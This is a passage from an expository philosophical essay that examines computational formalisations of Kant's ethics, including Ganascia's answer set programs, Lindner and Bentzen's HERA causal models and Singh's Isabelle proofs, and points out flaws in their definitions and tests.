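So I must tell the truth, even though it leads to my friend's murder. Ganascia adds a variation in which Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. I then stop trusting Peter but can still trust Paul, and the program has an answer set. He concludes that the program allows individual liars and excludes only adopting lying as a law for everyone.

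In the conference paper, the fourth rule has "ideal world" in place of the society and an extra "not", so that a world counts as ideal if there is someone I do *not* trust. As printed, the rule would accept lying and reject telling the truth. But Ganascia explains that one must be able to trust at least one person, and Larroque's (2014) slides on this work, *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, give the rule in the form above. The extra "not" is probably a misprint, especially as Ganascia reports that he tested his programs with a solver.

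Even the corrected program tests much less than Kant's example contains. The maxim can include a goal, but the goal Ganascia gives it is answering the question. The program omits the wish to protect a friend and the murderer's belief about whether you know who he is. Korsgaard's argument for lying to a murderer who hides his intentions depends on these details, so the program cannot represent it.

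The program contains no practical contradiction either, because no rule connects a lie with its success or failure. Lying fails the program's test because Ganascia wrote one rule that links it to distrust and another that excludes societies without trust. He explains that a society with a right to lie would be "a nightmare", which is close to Mill's reading of Kant. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, objects that Ganascia has turned the categorical imperative into a principle about consequences.

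The rules also permit too much, because they allow maxims by default. Suppose a user adds a maxim of killing anyone who asks an awkward question. Everyone would then have that maxim, but only lying produces distrust in this program, so I would still trust everyone. A society would still be possible, and the maxim would pass.

### Where the ranking of murder and lies comes in

Ganascia wrote two more programs for the same case. One represents what he calls Aristotelian ethics, in which you choose the action whose worst consequence is least bad. The programmer has to specify which things are worse than others. Ganascia specifies that lying is worse than anything it isn't explicitly better than, and likewise for murder, so each counts as worse than the other. In half of the answer sets I tell the truth, and in the other half I lie.

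To get only the lie, he adds a line saying that a lie is better than a murder. He acknowledges that no general principle supports this preference and that the programmer has to state it "without any justification". He sees Kant's system as an attempt to supply that justification, and he considers it an advantage that his Kantian program needs no ranking of actions. The program's great disadvantage, he says, is that many people will not accept its conclusion.

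Ganascia's other program represents Constant's view that people owe the truth only to those who deserve it. Its rules require a truthful answer unless the questioner does not deserve the truth, which is the case when the worst consequence of telling him is worse than lying. Every answer set contains the lie, and Ganascia points out that he got this result without stating that a lie is better than betraying a friend.

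Ganascia left out that line, but the new rule still uses the word "worse". Murder has to count as worse than lying, or the murderer would deserve the truth. If the entries from the Aristotelian program remain in place, as his description suggests, they make murder worse than lying, because murder is worse by default than anything not listed as an exception. They also imply that lying is worse than murder, but Constant's rule only uses the comparison in the first direction. The way Ganascia wrote the comparison thus turns a tie in the Aristotelian program into a clear verdict for lying.

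The ranking is easier to see in the code that Wright quotes from a companion article, Ganascia (2007), *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*. One rule makes lying worse than any other act except murder, an exception the programmer typed in. Larroque writes it simply as "worse(murder, lie)" and concludes that the designer of such a system supplies both its ethics and its causal rules.

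Writing the programs revealed a difference between Kant and Constant that is easy to miss in their essays. In the Kantian program, a statement has a speaker but no hearer, because Kant treats it as a public act. For Constant's program, Ganascia had to add the person addressed, because in Constant's view what you may say depends on who is asking.

### Wright's program for truthfulness and helping

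Wright argues that the answer sets in Ganascia's Aristotelian and Kantian programs only reflect choices Ganascia made while writing them. Wright also thinks that Ganascia, like many others, mistakes the subject of Kant's essay on lying. On Wright's reading, Kant is discussing a legal duty to be truthful in official declarations, such as testimony in court, and whether a wish to help someone could override it. Kant concludes that it could not, because a legal duty takes priority over ethical reasons and courts could not function without a rule against perjury.

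Wright's own program has three rules. One requires telling the truth in testimony, another permits lying to prevent harm, and the third requires lying to prevent harm. Each rule can have exceptions. The case is a witness under oath whose lie would protect somebody. Each rule may or may not apply, so there are eight combinations. Most are inconsistent or give no ruling, which leaves three answer sets, in which the witness must tell the truth, must lie, or may lie.

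The program deliberately leaves the conflict between duties unresolved, because Wright believes that a programmer has no authority to settle it and that a court or legislature should. If a court rules that preventing harm never excuses perjury, the programmer adds that exception to the two rules about lying. Only one answer set then remains, in which the witness must tell the truth. Wright suggests that Kant would have got the same result by allowing no exceptions to the truthfulness rule.

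This avoids Wright's charge against Ganascia, because the moral decision is explicit and a named authority makes it. It also means that the program performs no universal-law test, since the duty of truthfulness is one of its inputs.

### Lindner and Bentzen's causal models

Lindner and Bentzen formalised the Formula of Humanity. They justified the choice partly by saying that the Formula of Universal Law in effect remained an open problem, citing Powers's lack of detail and not mentioning Ganascia's program. Their idea is to work out from a small causal diagram whom an action uses and whom it benefits. They call the diagram a Kantian causal agency model. The user fills in the following parts:

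- the available actions
- background conditions, such as whether a light bulb is broken
- possible consequences
- equations saying what causes what, such as "the light is on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken"
- the goals of each action
- the people who matter morally, including the agent
- a list of which actions and consequences affect which people, and whether positively or negatively
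- the situation itself, meaning which action the agent performs and which background conditions hold

Here, *X* causes *Y* if both happen and *Y* would not have happened without *X* (a "but-for" cause). To check this, the software sets *X* to false, keeps the other equations unchanged and recalculates *Y*.

An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. On Reading 1, an action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and helps to cause one of the goals. On Reading 2, the action or one of its direct consequences only has to affect the person. An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means.

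The two readings disagree about the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a track with one person. On Reading 1 you may divert it, because the one person's death does not help save the five, who would survive even if the tram missed him. On Reading 2 you may not divert it, because doing so affects him and none of your goals benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the user.

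#### Suicide

Bob is in great pain and wants to kill himself. The model has one action, suicide, and one consequence, death, which is also the goal. The equation says that Bob is dead if he commits suicide. The list of effects has a single entry, that the act of suicide affects Bob, and the verdict is the same whether that entry is positive or negative. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The act of suicide affects Bob, according to the list.
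2. Without the suicide he would not be dead, so the act causes his death.
3. His death is the goal. The action therefore treats Bob as a means on Reading 1, and on Reading 2 as well, since the act itself affects him.
4. To treat him as an end, the goal would have to affect him positively. The list has no entry for the effect of death on Bob, so the action does not treat him as an end.
5. The action treats Bob as a means without treating him as an end, so it is impermissible.

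Lindner and Bentzen implemented all this in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a Python library intended for machines such as companion robots. The user describes a case in a short file and can then query it. For the suicide case, HERA returns "True" when asked if Bob is a means, "False" when asked if he is an end, and "False" when asked if the action is permissible. If the user changes suicide to amputating a leg, and death to survival that benefits Bob, the action becomes permissible.

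The verdict in the suicide case depends on step 4. Bob wants to die because of his pain, and many people would say that death benefits him by ending it. If a user adds "death affects Bob positively" to the list, the goal benefits him, the action treats him as an end, and suicide is permissible. Lindner and Bentzen leave the entry out because Bob no longer exists once he is dead and so cannot benefit. This is a philosophical position that the software cannot check. The example supports Olson's objection that "affect" is subjective in this sort of model, since two users can agree about every physical event and still get opposite verdicts.

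#### The false promise

Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. The action is borrowing, and its one consequence, which is also the goal, is that Bob keeps the money. Both affect Bob positively and Alice negatively. For Alice, the calculation is:

1. Borrowing affects Alice and causes Bob to keep the money, which is his goal. The action therefore treats her as a means on both readings.
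2. No goal affects her positively, so the action fails the first condition for treating her as an end.
3. The goal affects her negatively, so it fails the second condition too.
4. The action is impermissible.

The published version lists only Alice as a person who matters, although the definition requires the agent as well. An earlier version under the same title, by Bentzen and Lindner (2017), also includes Bob. Including him doesn't change the verdict, because the action treats him as a means and also benefits him.

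The model reaches the verdict Kantians expect, but it doesn't represent the promise, because it has no entry for what Bob says or what Alice believes. Replacing "borrow" with "steal" would leave every step the same. The action is wrong in this model because Alice loses money by it, whereas Kant objects that she cannot agree to a scheme that works only while she is ignorant of it. These explanations lead to different verdicts when the lender sees through the promise and is glad for Bob to have the money anyway. Korsgaard thinks the false promise still wrongs this lender, but in the causal model both effects on Alice would become positive, and the promise would be permissible.

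The definitions also make some innocent actions impermissible. Suppose Bob applies honestly for a job that Alice also wants, and the user enters that his getting it affects her negatively. His goal then harms her, and the action also treats her as a means, because the definition of a cause lets an event count as a cause of itself. Honest competition is therefore impermissible under these definitions, as is murdering a rival.

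The but-for definition of cause can also make the model too permissive. Lindner and Bentzen mention an agent who shoots a man already about to die from poison. Because the man would have died anyway, the shot does not count as the cause of his death. They say their own examples do not need a better definition. But if the user lists only the death, and not the shot, as affecting the victim, the model permits the shooting.

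#### Flowers, taxi drivers and patients

Lindner and Bentzen focus on a case where nobody suffers. Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice happy will make Celia happy. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, so Bob treats Alice as a means, but only Celia's happiness is among his goals, which makes the action impermissible under their principle. If Bob also aims at Alice's happiness, the action becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen agree that the first version is immoral, though they admit that their principle is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger to count the driver's earnings among his goals, and someone fighting off a murderer to also aim at keeping the murderer out of jail.

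On Korsgaard's preferred interpretation, it is enough that the driver could agree to the treatment, whatever the passenger's goals are. Lindner and Bentzen answer objections of this kind by saying that they are not trying to interpret Kant correctly, and that they only want their version of his ideas to be useful in machine ethics. That is a fair reply to a Kant scholar, but it doesn't address the case of honest job applicants. It also means that agreement between HERA and Kant on the false promise is weak evidence that HERA follows Kant's reasoning.

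Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, put the Formula of Humanity into answer set programming with a single rule, which is stricter still. An action is impermissible if it causes any event that involves people and is not one of the action's aims. Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease:

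| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Under Gamma, 30 of the cured survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The doctor aims only to cure, and the rule forbids all three treatments.

A Kantian might well agree that Gamma, which uses the organs of the dead to save others, is impermissible. But the program's reason does not depend on the use of organs, or even on a death. It also counts patients being "left unchanged" as an event that involves people and that the doctor does not aim at, so a harmless medicine that cured 99 patients and did nothing for one would be impermissible too. Berreby and colleagues criticise earlier systems for building moral answers directly into their programs. Their own rule names no forbidden action, but they tested it on only one example. Every treatment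 in that example is judged impermissible, so the test cannot reveal that the rule forbids too much.

#### Helping others and developing talents

The definitions so far cover strict duties. In Lindner and Bentzen's example of a wide duty, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. Both actions are permissible under these definitions, since Bob does not use Alice for anything by going about his business. Lindner and Bentzen add the meritorious principle, which requires choosing, among the permissible actions, one whose goals affect the most people positively. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her.

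The principle gives the right answer here but is much more demanding than Kant's imperfect duty to help, because it always requires the action that benefits the most people and allows a choice only when there is a tie. It also ignores how much each person gains, so it would rank giving sweets to two children above saving one from drowning.

Even the claim that Bob may refrain depends on how the user writes an equation. In the published model, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does *not rescue* her. When the software sets "refrain" to false, "rescue" remains false, so she still drowns, and refraining does not count as a cause of her death. The user could instead write that she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob *refrains*. The possible outcomes are the same, since Bob always does exactly one of the two, but refraining now counts as a cause of her death, and on Reading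 2 it is impermissible without any extra principle.

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the system cannot handle Kant's remaining example, in which Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Being lazy uses no one as a means. Both options benefit only Bob, so the meritorious principle produces a tie. Lindner and Bentzen could have broken the tie by adding people who would enjoy his paintings, but they decided against it because Kant describes developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

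## Proofs checked by computer in Isabelle

Singh built her system for a bachelor's thesis at Harvard College in 2022. According to Olson, Singh's paper was the only one at the time to have formalised the Formula of Universal Law. Singh planned to add the formula as an axiom to an existing deontic logic, then use Isabelle to derive verdicts on lies, jokes and the murderer at the door.

Isabelle accepted all three proofs. However, the definitions printed in the paper imply that the axiom prohibits every maxim it applies to, and that the assumptions behind the two "permissible" verdicts cannot all be true.

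### Obligation as a set of worlds

Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which can describe functions and sets of sets but has no operator for obligation. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, added one by translating a dyadic deontic logic devised by Carmo and Jones. Each sentence becomes the set of worlds where it is true. "Not *A*" becomes the set of worlds outside *A*, and "*A* → *B*" the set of worlds where *A* is false or *B* is true. The arrow is therefore the material conditional, evaluated separately at each world.

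For obligation, the translation uses a function called *ob*. Given a context, which is a set of worlds, *ob* returns the sentences that are obligatory in it, and O{*B*|*A*} is true when *B* is one of the sentences in *ob*(*A*). The function has to meet five conditions:

1. A contradiction is never obligatory.
2. If two sentences are true at the same worlds within a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
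3. If several things are obligatory in a context and can all hold there together, their conjunction is obligatory too.
4. If *B* is obligatory in context *A*, then "*B* or not *A*" is obligatory in any wider context.
5. An obligation still holds in a narrower context as long as someone could still fulfil it there.

Under the fifth condition, the duty to keep a promise lapses in a context where you have already broken it, because you can no longer fulfil it. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) compares this logic with standard deontic logic and identifies its robustness in such cases as the difference between them. Singh also sees the logic as an answer to Powers's demand for non-monotonic reasoning, because an obligation can lapse when the context changes.

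Benzmüller and colleagues proved that a sentence is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when its translation follows in higher-order logic from these five conditions and three more about which worlds count as alternatives to which. Any prover for higher-order logic can therefore prove theorems of this deontic logic. Researchers have since applied the technique to other moral arguments. For example, Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, apply it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

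### Singh's definitions

Singh added about 100 lines to this base. She writes a maxim as (*C*, *A*, *G*), for circumstances, act and goal. *C* and *G* are ordinary sentences, true or false at each world. *A* is an open sentence, which needs a person to complete it: "falsely promises to repay a loan" becomes true or false once we say who promises. With *s* for a person and *M* for the maxim, her definitions are:

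| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| *s* wills *M* | *C* → *A*(*s*), at every world |
| *M* is effective for *s* | *s* wills *M* if and only if *G*, at every world |
| *M* is not universalizable for *s* | If everyone wills *M*, then *M* is not effective for *s* |
| *M* is well-formed for *s* | ¬(*C* → *G*) and ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*)), at every world |

The axiom states that if a maxim is well-formed for a person and not universalizable for that person, it is prohibited for them.

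On this account, willing a maxim means living by it. If I will the maxim of the false promise, I make a false promise whenever I need cash. Effectiveness is meant to capture Korsgaard's practical reading.

Only the act has a variable for the person, so universalizing a maxim changes who acts but not the circumstances or goal. If the circumstances *C* are "I am short of money", the universal version has everyone promising falsely whenever *I* am short of money. In Kant's version, each person promises falsely when they themselves are short of money.

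Well-formedness is Singh's own addition. She found that the axiom leads to inconsistency if it also covers maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. She does not print the derivation, but it is easy to reconstruct if "prohibited" means that refraining from the act is obligatory in the circumstances. Suppose there is at least one world in which I skip breakfast:

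1. "If I eat breakfast, I eat breakfast" is true everywhere, so I will the maxim at every world.
2. The goal is false at the world where I skip breakfast. The maxim is therefore not effective, and so not universalizable.
3. Without the restriction, the axiom prohibits the maxim, so in the context where I eat breakfast I am obliged not to eat it.
4. Within that context, not eating breakfast is a contradiction, and a contradiction is never obligatory.

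Singh concludes that the Formula of Universal Law cannot hold for badly formed maxims. She finds this philosophically interesting because a principle of the form "when X, do X for the sake of X" could not guide anyone's action. She offers the discovery as evidence that automated ethics can help philosophers make progress.

### Two checks on the axiom

Before adding the axiom, Singh used the countermodel finder Nitpick to check whether it already followed from Carmo and Jones's logic, in which case it would have added nothing. Nitpick showed that it did not follow by finding a countermodel with one world and one person, in which the maxim's circumstances are true and its act and goal are both false.

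After adding the axiom, Singh checked whether the enlarged logic was consistent. Nitpick, Isabelle's model finder, found a model with one world and two people in which all the axioms hold. Singh also ran eight tests of the system's general properties, such as whether obligations can contradict each other.

The second check covers only the axioms. Each of the three proofs adds its own assumptions about lies, jokes or murderers, and the paper reports no check that these assumptions can be true together.

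### Lying and joking

The proofs about lying and joking start from almost the same five assumptions. The fourth, which Singh calls the convention of trust, says that if everyone utters a given statement as a falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle scripts name the assumptions behind each step, which makes it possible to compare what Singh assumed with what the proofs used:

| Assumption | Lying is prohibited | Joking is permissible |
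|---|---|---|
| 1. The maxim *m* consists of circumstances, an act and a goal | Used | Used |
| 2. *m* is well-formed for everyone at every world | Used | Used |
| 3. *m* is a lie (first proof) or a joke (second proof) | **Not used** | Used |
| 4. Convention of trust | **Not used** | Not used |
| 5. The circumstances hold at every world | Used | Not used |
| The Formula of Universal Law | Used | **Not used** |

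Singh describes a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. These assumptions suggest a Kantian argument. If everyone wills the maxim and the circumstances hold, everyone utters the falsehood, and by the convention of trust nobody believes it. The liar then wills the maxim without achieving its goal, so the maxim is ineffective and therefore not universalizable.

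The proof in the paper has the same stages but uses different facts. It first uses assumptions 1, 2 and 5 to show that if everyone wills *m*, the goal fails whenever the circumstances hold. It then uses assumptions 1 and 2 to derive that *m* is not universalizable, and the axiom and assumption 2 to derive that *m* is prohibited. The proof doesn't depend on the maxim being about lying. Every step would still be valid if we replaced "*m* is a lie" with "*m* is the honest repayment of a debt". Singh calls the convention of trust the deepest assumption in her argument, but she could delete it without affecting the proof.

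The second proof, like the first, does not depend on the convention of trust, and it does not depend on the axiom either. Joking and lying both involve saying something false, but a joke's goal does not require anyone to believe it. Singh says that the system can distinguish the two because it represents maxims in enough detail. But a proof that joking passes the universal-law test should use some fact about what would happen if everyone joked, and this one does not.

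### Lying to the murderer

In the third proof, a murderer called Bill asks where Sara is, and I say she is out. Singh follows Korsgaard in restricting the case to a murderer who hides his intentions, and she makes six assumptions:

1. The murderer's maxim is well-formed for him.
2. My maxim is well-formed for me.
3. My lie protects the victim only if the murderer believes she is not at home.
4. If one person believes that another is uttering a statement as a falsehood, he does not believe the statement.
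5. If a maxim is universalized and one person believes that another takes himself to be in its circumstances, the first believes that the second performs the act.
6. There is a murderer at the door at every world.

Singh considers the fourth assumption almost true by definition and the fifth the most substantial. It is meant to capture Korsgaard's point that the murderer does not think you know who he is.

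The proof cites only the first and sixth assumptions. Singh notes in a comment that the common-sense assumptions are "not strong enough to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar" and that the proof therefore does not need them. But this describes permission by default, and failing to derive a prohibition does not prove the lemma, which states that the lie is permissible wherever the assumptions hold. Proving that from Korsgaard's argument would require showing that the lie still works when everyone tells it. Assumptions 3 to 5 specify when the murderer would disbelieve me and what follows if he does, but none of them establishes that he believes me.

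### What well-formedness rules out

The unused assumptions have a common explanation. Singh doesn't discuss it, but a reader can derive it by hand from the printed definitions. A material conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So, for any maxim *M* that is well-formed for a person *s* at every world:

1. ¬(*C* → *G*) holds at every world, so the circumstances are true and the goal is false everywhere.
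2. ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*)) holds at every world, so *s* never performs the act.
3. Willing *M* means *C* → *A*(*s*). This is false everywhere, so *s* never wills *M*.
4. Since *s* is one of the people in question, it is never true that everyone wills *M*.
5. The sentence "if everyone wills *M*, then *M* is not effective" is therefore true, because its "if" part is always false. *M* counts as not universalizable.
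6. The axiom prohibits *M*.

The problem comes from the second half of well-formedness, ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*)), which is the negation of willing the maxim. Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances contain the act, but her condition excludes every maxim that the agent acts on at even one world. The axiom then prohibits every remaining maxim, whether it concerns lying, repaying debts or feeding a child.

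The definitions even classify these maxims as effective. A maxim is effective when the agent wills it at exactly the worlds where its goal is achieved, and here the agent never wills the maxim and the goal is never achieved. So step 5 does not depend on the maxim failing when everyone adopts it.

The axiom requires the circumstance to be true and the goal to be false at *every* world, including the imagined one in which everyone acts on the maxim, but Kant's test needs the agent to act in that world. Singh may have been thinking of the moment before an action. She says that in the false-promise example the circumstance "when I am strapped for cash" is true in the real world, while the goal of getting easy money is false. That is a sensible description of someone deciding what to do.

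The lying proof needed nothing about lies or trust because well-formedness already makes the goal false everywhere. Its first step, that the goal fails if everyone wills the maxim, therefore follows immediately. The proof is vacuous because the condition that everyone wills the maxim is never met. The proof's assumptions can all be true together, for instance in a world where nobody ever utters the falsehood.

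Nitpick's countermodel has the same pattern of true circumstances, false act and false goal, because any counterexample to the axiom must contain a well-formed maxim. But the countermodel is weak evidence that Singh's code matches the printed definition. It has only one world, so "at every world" and "at some world" are equivalent, and it would also fit a weaker definition of well-formedness.

### Why the two permissions are vacuous

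The proofs about joking and the murderer fail in a different way. Each assumes that its maxim is well-formed for me. The axiom, which always applies, then makes the maxim prohibited, but Isabelle has proved from the same assumptions that it is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions contradict the axiom. Isabelle could prove anything from contradictory premises, including that the joke is prohibited.

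The facts cited in Singh's two permissibility proofs also suggest that the premises are contradictory. If "prohibited" means that refraining is obligatory, then to show that joking is *not* prohibited, Isabelle must show that refraining from joking is not obligatory. In the embedding by Benzmüller and colleagues, proofs that something is not obligatory use the conditions on *ob*, such as the rule that a contradiction is never obligatory. Neither of Singh's proofs cites any of these conditions. Without a fact about *ob*, the conclusion can only follow from a contradiction in the premises.

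In the joking proof, the contradiction is probably between assumptions 2 and 3. The natural way to write "the goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood" is that the goal is achieved at some world where nobody believes it. But well-formedness requires that the goal is never achieved, so no joke of this kind can be well-formed. A goal that is never achieved also trivially "requires" belief, because a material conditional with a false first part is true. These definitions therefore count every well-formed maxim of uttering a falsehood as a lie.

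The source of the contradiction in the murderer proof is harder to locate, because the paper does not state the murderer's maxim. If his act in that maxim is coming to the door, then he never does so under the first assumption and always does so under the sixth. This is a guess, but it would explain why the proof cites only those two assumptions.

### How much depends on the printed definitions

The paper describes lies and jokes in comments and doesn't formally define "prohibited" or "permissible". Singh's public code must define all four, and it may also define well-formedness differently from the paper. The printed proofs already differ slightly from the printed definition, because they evaluate willing at each world separately while the definition covers all worlds at once. Neither that difference nor the placement of the brackets in the definition of "not universalizable" affects the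 derivation above, but a different definition of well-formedness could.

The result about joking is more secure than the result about the murderer. The lying proof uses only assumptions 1, 2 and 5, and the joking proof makes the same assumptions about its own maxim. Every step of the lying proof therefore applies to the joke and shows that it is prohibited. This holds however the code defines well-formedness, provided the published scripts are accurate. Together, the two proofs make the joking maxim both prohibited and permissible. If Singh's definitions allow both at once, her assumptions may be consistent, but then a verdict of "permissible" would not mean that someone may act on the maxim.

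In the murderer case, the contradiction depends on the printed definitions. The third proof assumes that my maxim is well-formed for me, while the lying proof assumes that the maxim is well-formed for everyone, so the lying proof cannot be reused unchanged.

### What the axiom adds to the logic

Under the same reading of "prohibited", the axiom adds only O{⊤|⊤} to the logic, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. If a maxim is well-formed, its circumstances hold at every world and the agent refrains at every world. Prohibiting it therefore means that, in the context of all worlds, something true at all worlds is obligatory, which is O{⊤|⊤}. The result is the same for every well-formed maxim, whatever its act.

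This is a very weak claim, because it follows as soon as anything is obligatory in any context. Suppose that *B* is obligatory in context *A*:

1. *A* and *B* must be true together at some world. Otherwise *B* would be a contradiction within *A*, and contradictions are never obligatory.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds where both are true. *B* can still be fulfilled there, so it is still obligatory.
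3. Within that narrower context, "*A* and *B*" is true at the same worlds as *B*, so it is obligatory as well.
4. Now widen the context to all worlds. By the fourth condition on *ob*, "(*A* and *B*) or not (*A* and *B*)" is obligatory. That sentence is always true, which gives O{⊤|⊤}.

On this reading, the axiom is equivalent to the statement that at least one thing is obligatory in at least one context. This explains both of Nitpick's results. The axiom fails in a model with no obligations, which Carmo and Jones's conditions allow, and it is consistent because a model with a single trivial obligation satisfies it. Neither result shows that the axiom captures Kant's formula.

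### What a repair would involve

An obvious repair is to require only that the circumstances guarantee neither the act nor the goal. There would have to be some world where the circumstances hold and the agent doesn't act, and some world where they hold and the goal fails. This still excludes the breakfast maxim. If willing is evaluated world by world, it also allows worlds in which everyone wills the maxim being tested, so the Kantian argument about lying could contribute to the proof.

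The definition of effectiveness would cause the next problem. One example is the maxim "When I am short of money, I will work overtime to earn some". At a world where I am short of money and don't work overtime but win the lottery, the goal is achieved although I do not will the maxim, so the maxim is not effective. It is then not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits working overtime regardless of what would happen if everyone did it.

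Worlds where the circumstances don't arise are also a problem. If I am not short of money, the conditional "if I am short of money, I work overtime" is true, so I count as willing the maxim, and its goal must be achieved there too. Repairing the definition would require specifying that the action brings about the goal in the circumstances where the agent acts, which the material conditional cannot express. Singh would also have to rerun the consistency check, because an axiom that covers more maxims can conflict with the conditions on *ob* in new ways.

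### What Isabelle guarantees

If Isabelle accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, definitions and stated assumptions. Nothing above suggests that Isabelle made a mistake, because valid reasoning from contradictory assumptions can prove any conclusion.

Isabelle doesn't check that the assumptions can all be true together, or that a definition means what its name suggests. It treats "lie" and "well-formed" only as labels for formulas, and it ignores comments, including those that explain why jokes differ from lies. Singh argues that her system is explainable because Isabelle can list the facts used in a proof. That list is useful only to someone who compares it with the argument the proof is supposed to represent.

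Some simple tests would have exposed the problem:

- Ask Nitpick for a model of each proof's assumptions together with the axiom.
- Try to prove the opposite verdict from the same assumptions.
- Remove the moral content, such as "*m* is a lie", and see whether the proof still goes through.

Passing all of these tests would not show that the premises fit Kant. Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, and Korsgaard disagree about which maxim a person acts on when lying to the murderer. If the definitions are sound, a user could encode either version of the maxim, and Isabelle would accept a valid proof of the corresponding verdict.

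## Tests of general properties

A verdict on a case such as the false promise depends on the facts someone supplies about lenders and trust. Singh also ran tests that need no such facts. She wrote down properties that she thinks any version of Kant's ethics should have, such as that obligations never contradict each other, and then looked for a proof or a countermodel for each. A proof of a general property applies to every maxim, not just the one in a particular case.

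Singh built on LogiKEy, an earlier framework with the same experimental approach. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), its developers propose entering an ethical or legal theory into a theorem prover, deriving predictions from it and assessing them.

### The eight tests and their scores

Singh scored her own system and two others. The first is Carmo and Jones's deontic logic with nothing added, which she calls a control group. The second is her Isabelle implementation of Kroy's 1976 rule that what is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone.

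| Property | Reason for requiring it | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formalised principle does not already follow from the deontic logic | The logic contains no categorical imperative, so whatever it already implies is too weak to be one | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone | Everyone has the same access to reason, and Kant's principle stops people making exceptions of themselves | Fails | Passes | Passes |
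| Obligations never contradict each other | Nobody could fulfil both, and Kant held that "ought" implies "can" | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Distributive property: having a duty to do *A* and a duty to do *B* is the same as having a duty to do both | The two descriptions seem to mean the same thing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Actions that not everyone could perform are prohibited | Nobody can will an action in a world where universal practice makes it impossible | Fails | Fails | Passes |
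| The system represents maxims | Kant judges maxims, not acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The system can prohibit conventional acts | False promising is wrong because the practice of promising would collapse | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The system can prohibit natural acts | Murder is wrong even though it remains possible when everyone does it | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Singh's system therefore scores eight, Kroy's two and the bare logic none.

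Kroy's rule is about permissions, but it also makes obligations universal if it covers omissions. Suppose Ann must repay her debts and Ben need not. Ben may then leave his debts unpaid, so by Kroy's rule Ann may leave hers unpaid too, which contradicts her obligation.

### Two tests of one property

Singh prints a proof that the distributive property rules out contradictory obligations. Written out, it runs as follows:

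1. Suppose *A* and not-*A* are both obligatory.
2. By the distributive property, "*A* and not-*A*" is obligatory.
3. That sentence is true at no world, and in this logic nothing impossible is obligatory.
4. So *A* and not-*A* cannot both be obligatory.

Any system that passes the distributive test must therefore also pass the test for contradictions. Singh proves only this direction, but the reverse also holds in Carmo and Jones's logic, if "obligatory" means obligatory in the context of all worlds. It follows from the conditions that Benzmüller and colleagues list for the function *ob*. The derivation starts by showing that if *P* is obligatory, so is anything *P* guarantees:

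1. Suppose *P* is obligatory and *Q* is true wherever *P* is true.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds where *P* is true or *Q* is false. *P* can still be fulfilled there, so it is still obligatory.
3. Widen the context to all worlds again. By the fourth condition, "*P*, or outside the narrower context" is obligatory.
4. The worlds outside the narrower context are those where *Q* is true and *P* is false. The sentence in step 3 is therefore true exactly where *Q* is, so *Q* is obligatory.

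Half of the distributive property is that if "*A* and *B*" is obligatory, then *A* and *B* are each obligatory, which follows immediately. The other half is that if *A* and *B* are each obligatory, then so is "*A* and *B*". If they can be true together, this follows from the third condition on *ob*. If they can't, *B* implies not-*A*, so not-*A* is obligatory as well as *A*, which is impossible in a system without contradictory obligations.

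So every system built on this logic passes both tests or fails both, and Singh's table counts one property twice.

A small countermodel shows why the bare logic fails. It has two worlds, one where you keep a promise and one where you break it, and everything that is possible in a context is obligatory there. The model satisfies all five conditions on *ob*. Keeping the promise and breaking it are each obligatory, but doing both is impossible and so not obligatory. Kroy's rule doesn't help, because it compares people with each other and excludes nothing when there is only one person.

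It is harder to explain why Singh's table lists her system as passing the tests for the distributive property, "obligations never contradict", and "what is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone". The paper contains no proofs of these properties. On the natural reading of "prohibited", her printed axiom holds in any situation where at least one thing is obligatory. Any countermodel to one of the three properties contains an obligation, so every countermodel for the bare logic also satisfies Singh's axiom and refutes the property for her system.

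Her code may define the terms differently from the paper. She may also have stated these tests only for well-formed maxims. If so, her system passes trivially, because under the printed definition nobody ever performs the act in a well-formed maxim, so the act can't be obligatory and there are no duties to conflict.

### Whether Kant allows duties to conflict

Kant would accept that obligations never contradict each other. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he calls a conflict of duties inconceivable, because a duty makes an action necessary and two opposed actions cannot both be necessary. He thinks only "grounds of obligation" can conflict, which are considerations that support a duty without settling what the duty is.

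Suppose you could spend this evening either with a sick parent or helping a neighbour. Each person's need is a ground of obligation. If your parent's need is the stronger ground, your only duty is to stay with your parent, and you break no duty by not helping the neighbour.

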